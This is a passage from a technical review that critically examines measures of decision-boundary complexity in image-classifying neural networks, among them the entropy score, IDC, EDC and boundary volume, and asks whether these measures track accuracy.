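On both tasks, the more accurate networks had lower scores. Rank tests gave p-values close to 0, but these show only that the scores of particular trained networks differ. The evidence for a link to accuracy is one ranking of two networks and one of three, and both would match by chance one time in twelve if score and accuracy were unrelated. The accuracy of the worst cat and dog network was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

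### What the score responds to

Guan and Loew warn that their score is meaningless for a single network and should not be compared across data sets. Even a flat boundary, the simplest there is, can get almost the highest possible score. In 30 dimensions it extends in 29 directions, and if the boundary points spread evenly over all of them, the score is log 29 / log 30 = 0.99. In a patch of only 31 points, chance makes the spread less even, which lowers the expected score to about 0.85 for normally distributed points. The breast cancer networks scored less than a seventh of that, even though their boundaries can't be simpler than flat.

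Those low scores must come largely from how the points spread. A patch that scores 0.087 is about as uneven as one with 91% of its variation in one direction and 9% in another. Differences in scale between the features could cause this. The area of cell nuclei runs into the thousands while some other features are below 1, so area would dominate every patch if Guan and Loew used the raw values.

The score also depends on the data because of how a patch is constructed. If a is the single example and b₁, b₂ and so on are the neighbours, each boundary point has the form λᵢa + (1 − λᵢ)bᵢ. When all the lines in a patch cross the boundary at the same λ, the boundary points are a shrunken copy of the neighbours. Shrinking doesn't change the shares, so the boundary points have the same score as the neighbours. The network therefore affects the score only if λ varies from line to line.

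Variation in λ moves the boundary points towards or away from a, so it can reflect ripples in the boundary. In two dimensions ripples raise the score, because a straight boundary has only one direction and ripples add a second. In 30 dimensions large ripples lower it. The table assumes many points that vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 29 directions along the boundary, while ripples add variation in the remaining direction:

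| Standard deviation of the ripples | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.38 |

In this example, the roughest boundary gets the lowest score. Guan and Loew call a low score necessary but not sufficient for a simple boundary, but here it isn't even necessary, because the flat boundary has a high score. Their rankings could still be right for their own networks, but a lower score is not a reliable sign of a simpler boundary.

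The cat and dog scores also can't follow the published formula. Sixteen points vary in at most 15 directions, so dividing by log 67,500 would keep every score below 0.25. Guan and Loew report scores of 0.85 and above, so they must have divided by something much smaller, perhaps the logarithm of the number of points. The different divisor doesn't change the order of the three networks if they used the same one for all of them.

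### Changes of class between borderline examples

Karimi and colleagues call their first measure IDC, for input-space decision boundary complexity. They join random pairs of DeepDIG's borderline examples with straight lines, run the network at m points along each line, and divide the number of changes of class by m. IDC is the average of this ratio over many lines. It depends on m, because using more points without finding new changes lowers the ratio.

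IDC and the entropy score can fall at opposite extremes. Suppose one class fills the inside of a circle. Boundary points spread evenly around the circle get an entropy score of 1 if they are scored together. But a line between any two of them runs through the inside, where the class never changes, so IDC is close to 0.

Karimi and colleagues computed IDC for one pair of classes per data set: the digits 1 and 2, trousers and pullovers, and cars and birds. The table also gives their measures of the networks' internal features, EDC1 and EDC2 (embedding-space decision boundary complexity):

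| Network | Test accuracy | IDC | EDC1, test images | EDC1, borderline | EDC2, test images | EDC2, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.75% | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 99.18% | 39.73% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.57% | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 99.72% | 58.36% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 89.11% | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 99.40% | 37.09% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.24% | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 99.01% | 83.34% |
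| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 82.68% | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 99.45% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 84.71% | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 99.65% | 38.51% |

On all three data sets, the more accurate network has the higher IDC. The gap is about twofold on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and small on CIFAR-10. Karimi and colleagues suggest that someone might still choose the fully connected networks for their simpler boundaries, since their test accuracy is only slightly lower. Under Guan and Loew's hypothesis, those networks should be more accurate, but the hypothesis applies only to networks that fit their training data about equally well, and Karimi and colleagues don't report training accuracies.

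They attribute GoogleNet's higher IDC to its complex structure and excessive number of parameters, but their table lists 6.2 million parameters for GoogleNet and 21.3 million for ResNet.

DeepDIG itself could cause part of the gap in IDC between convolutional and fully connected networks. It trains new autoencoders for each network, and the borderline examples they generate could be closer together for one network than for another. Lines between closer examples cross fewer regions, which lowers IDC even if the boundary is the same.

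Karimi and colleagues also measured IDC for all 45 pairs of digits on the convolutional MNIST network. Among the pairs that include 0, IDC was highest for 0 and 9 and lowest for 0 and 5. They attribute the high value to the round stroke that 0 and 9 share, and suggest using these IDC profiles to find the classes a network is likely to confuse. Comparing the profile with the network's actual errors would be a stronger test than comparing it with the shapes of the digits.

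### Measures in the internal features

The other two DeepDIG measures use the linear separator that Karimi and colleagues trained on each network's internal features. EDC1 is the average distance from the separator, and EDC2 is the separator's accuracy. For EDC2, the correct answer for a borderline example is its source class.

The paper interprets EDC2 in two opposite ways. When defining it, the paper treats a higher value for borderline examples as a sign of a more complicated boundary. In the results, it treats a lower value as the sign of complexity, and on that reading finds a strong correlation between EDC2 and IDC. The correlation coefficient across the six networks is about −0.86, though the correlation comes mostly from the two fully connected networks.

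Both readings are doubtful because the last layer of each network is linear. This makes the boundary in the internal features a flat plane, so differences in EDC2 can't reflect differences in the boundary's complexity.

If the separator coincides with the network's own plane, the borderline examples lie almost exactly on it. Small errors left by the bisection then determine which side each one falls on, and EDC2 should be near 50%. If the separator is parallel to the plane but slightly to one side, it puts every borderline example in the same class. That is right for one source class and wrong for the other, which again gives 50% if the two groups are the same size. EDC2 can reach a value such as 83% only if the altered trousers and the altered pullovers lie in different parts of the plane and the separator is tilted so that it divides them. EDC2 therefore depends on the tilt of the separator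 and on where DeepDIG's outputs lie.

As this argument predicts, Walker found in his tests of DeepDIG that EDC2 stayed near 0.5 on simple data sets whose boundaries differed in complexity. It also stayed near 0.5 when he made the autoencoders' weight so large that the borderline examples bunched together. He used the definition in which a higher value means a more complicated boundary, but the direction makes little difference for values this close to 0.5.

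Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, also looked for complexity in the internal features, but used real training images instead of borderline examples. Yao applied PCA to the features that VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, produced for CIFAR-10's training cats and dogs, and plotted them along the first two principal directions. To colour the rest of the plot, Yao gave each location the average features of the nearest training images and ran the network's last layer on them. The finished network, with 100% training accuracy, had a nearly straight boundary, and the first direction alone separated the two classes. Slightly earlier versions of the same network, with training accuracy just above 99%, had blurred and tangled regions where cats and dogs overlapped.

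Yao concludes that the complexity of the boundary appears late in training and then vanishes, which would make it a poor way to rank finished networks. But the exact boundary in the features is flat throughout training, again because the last layer is linear, and only the mixing of cats and dogs disappears. The tangles in the plots probably come from reducing 512 features to two and averaging the features of neighbouring images.

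Mixing may still be useful to measure. In the version of VGG19 with 99.87% training accuracy, cats and dogs were the most mixed of the pairs that Yao plotted, and they are the two classes that VGG19 misclassifies most often on test images. When Yao compared networks at the same training accuracy, 99.5%, cats and dogs formed more compact clusters in ResNet18, which generalises better than VGG19. These comparisons rely on looking at plots, but they suggest that the stage of training can affect a ranking as much as the choice of examples.

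### Boundary volume in three regions

A cleaner test would change the examples while keeping the networks and the measure fixed. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) came close to running it in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. They measure the size of the boundary within a chosen region, like the length of a curve or the area of a sheet. A folded sheet has more area than a flat one that fills the same box, so they expect a larger boundary to mean a more complicated network.

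Nobody can measure the boundary directly, so they measure a thin strip around it. If everything in the strip is within a small distance ε of the boundary, the strip's volume is roughly proportional to the size of the boundary. They estimate it in three steps:

1. Draw 100,000 random points from the region.
2. Attack each point once, changing every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error.
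3. Count the share of points whose predicted class changes.

They define three regions. The first is the whole space of possible images, which they leave out of their results because the measurements were too noisy. The second surrounds the training images, and the third surrounds interpolated boundary points, which they find by bisection as Guan and Loew suggest. The last two regions are wide. In most of the experiments, each pixel can differ by up to 0.2 from the central image, which for MNIST adds noise with a typical length of 3.2. That is more than the distance of 2.83 between Goodfellow's 4 and 9.

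Burfitt and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, ten for each setting:

| Network and data | Dropout with the best test accuracy | Volume near training images, as dropout rises | Volume near interpolated points, as dropout rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST (SGD) | highest rate | falls throughout | rises throughout |
| Convolutional, MNIST (Adam) | about 0.4 | lowest at 0.3 | mostly rises |
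| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | 0.3 to 0.4 | lowest at about 0.3 | rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | levels off from 0.3 | lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | rises slightly, noisy |
| Fully connected, MNIST (SGD) | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | falls throughout |
| Fully connected, MNIST (Adam) | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | rises throughout |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | where the last column peaks | falls throughout | rises, then falls |
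| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | alternates | lowest at the same three rates |

(SGD and Adam are two standard training algorithms. Where the table names neither, the networks used Adam.)

For convolutional networks, the volume near training images is a fair guide to accuracy because it reaches its minimum at or just before the best dropout rate. The volume near interpolated points is not, because it mostly keeps rising with dropout. Both volumes increase beyond the minimum, but below it they rank the networks in opposite orders. The disagreement is greatest for the MNIST networks trained with SGD, where the network with the most dropout has the simplest boundary near training images but the most complicated near interpolated points. The abstract's claim that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks therefore holds, at best, near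 the training images.

The fully connected networks show no consistent pattern. The best accuracy coincides with the largest volume near interpolated points on FashionMNIST and with the smallest on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, changing only the training algorithm reverses the trend near interpolated points, although the best dropout rate barely changes. Burfitt and colleagues note that the best accuracy always occurs near a turning point in one of the two volumes. But the turning point can be a maximum or a minimum, in either region, so this rule can't predict which of two networks will be better.

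The attack can miss a boundary that is within reach, so each volume is a lower bound. The researchers also noticed that in networks trained for a long time, many points far from the boundary have gradients of almost zero, which makes the attack fail. Dropout may change how often this happens, in which case the attack could cause part of a trend. However, the ranking of ten MNIST networks stayed the same over a range of values of ε.

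Unstable trends are common among measures of this kind. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested measures that researchers compute from a finished network to explain its accuracy. One is the path norm, which summarises the sizes of the network's weights. For a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 changed the path norm from about 0.1 to more than 100,000 at small training set sizes, and changed how it varied with the amount of data, while the test error hardly changed. Zhang and Louis argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should test it against small changes in training. For boundary measures, it would make sense to test the effect of changing the sampling method too.

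### Rankings that survive a change of examples

Large differences between training methods seem to appear whichever examples are chosen. Adversarial training flattened the boundary at both kinds of point that Paiton and colleagues measured, and Yang, Khanna and colleagues found the same ranking of training methods by boundary thickness along both kinds of line. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affects curvature and distance much more than the network's design or test accuracy does.

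Even a ranking of classifiers that stays the same when the examples change may be a poor guide to their accuracy. Paiton and colleagues studied an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 95.25% of test images correctly, and an adversarially trained one, which had a flatter boundary but classified 90.83% correctly. If flatter means simpler, Guan and Loew would predict the opposite.

Rankings of classifiers by distance are less stable. The classifiers that Buzhinsky and colleagues found more robust in latent space were not more robust to pixel attacks, so the best classifier by one distance may not be the best by the other.

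Interpolated points can also fail to distinguish two networks. In the invented example with 1,000 numbers per input, the interpolated points are the same whether or not the classifier puts weight on the extra number that is always 0 in real data. The entropy score would therefore be the same for both versions of the classifier, as would IDC if someone computed it on those points.

No published study appears to have computed Guan and Loew's score on DeepDIG's outputs, or IDC on interpolated points. Doing both for the three cat and dog networks would be a small experiment. It would require training 12 autoencoders for DeepDIG, four per network, and running each measure on both sets of points. Retraining each network several times would show how much of any change in the ranking is due to chance.
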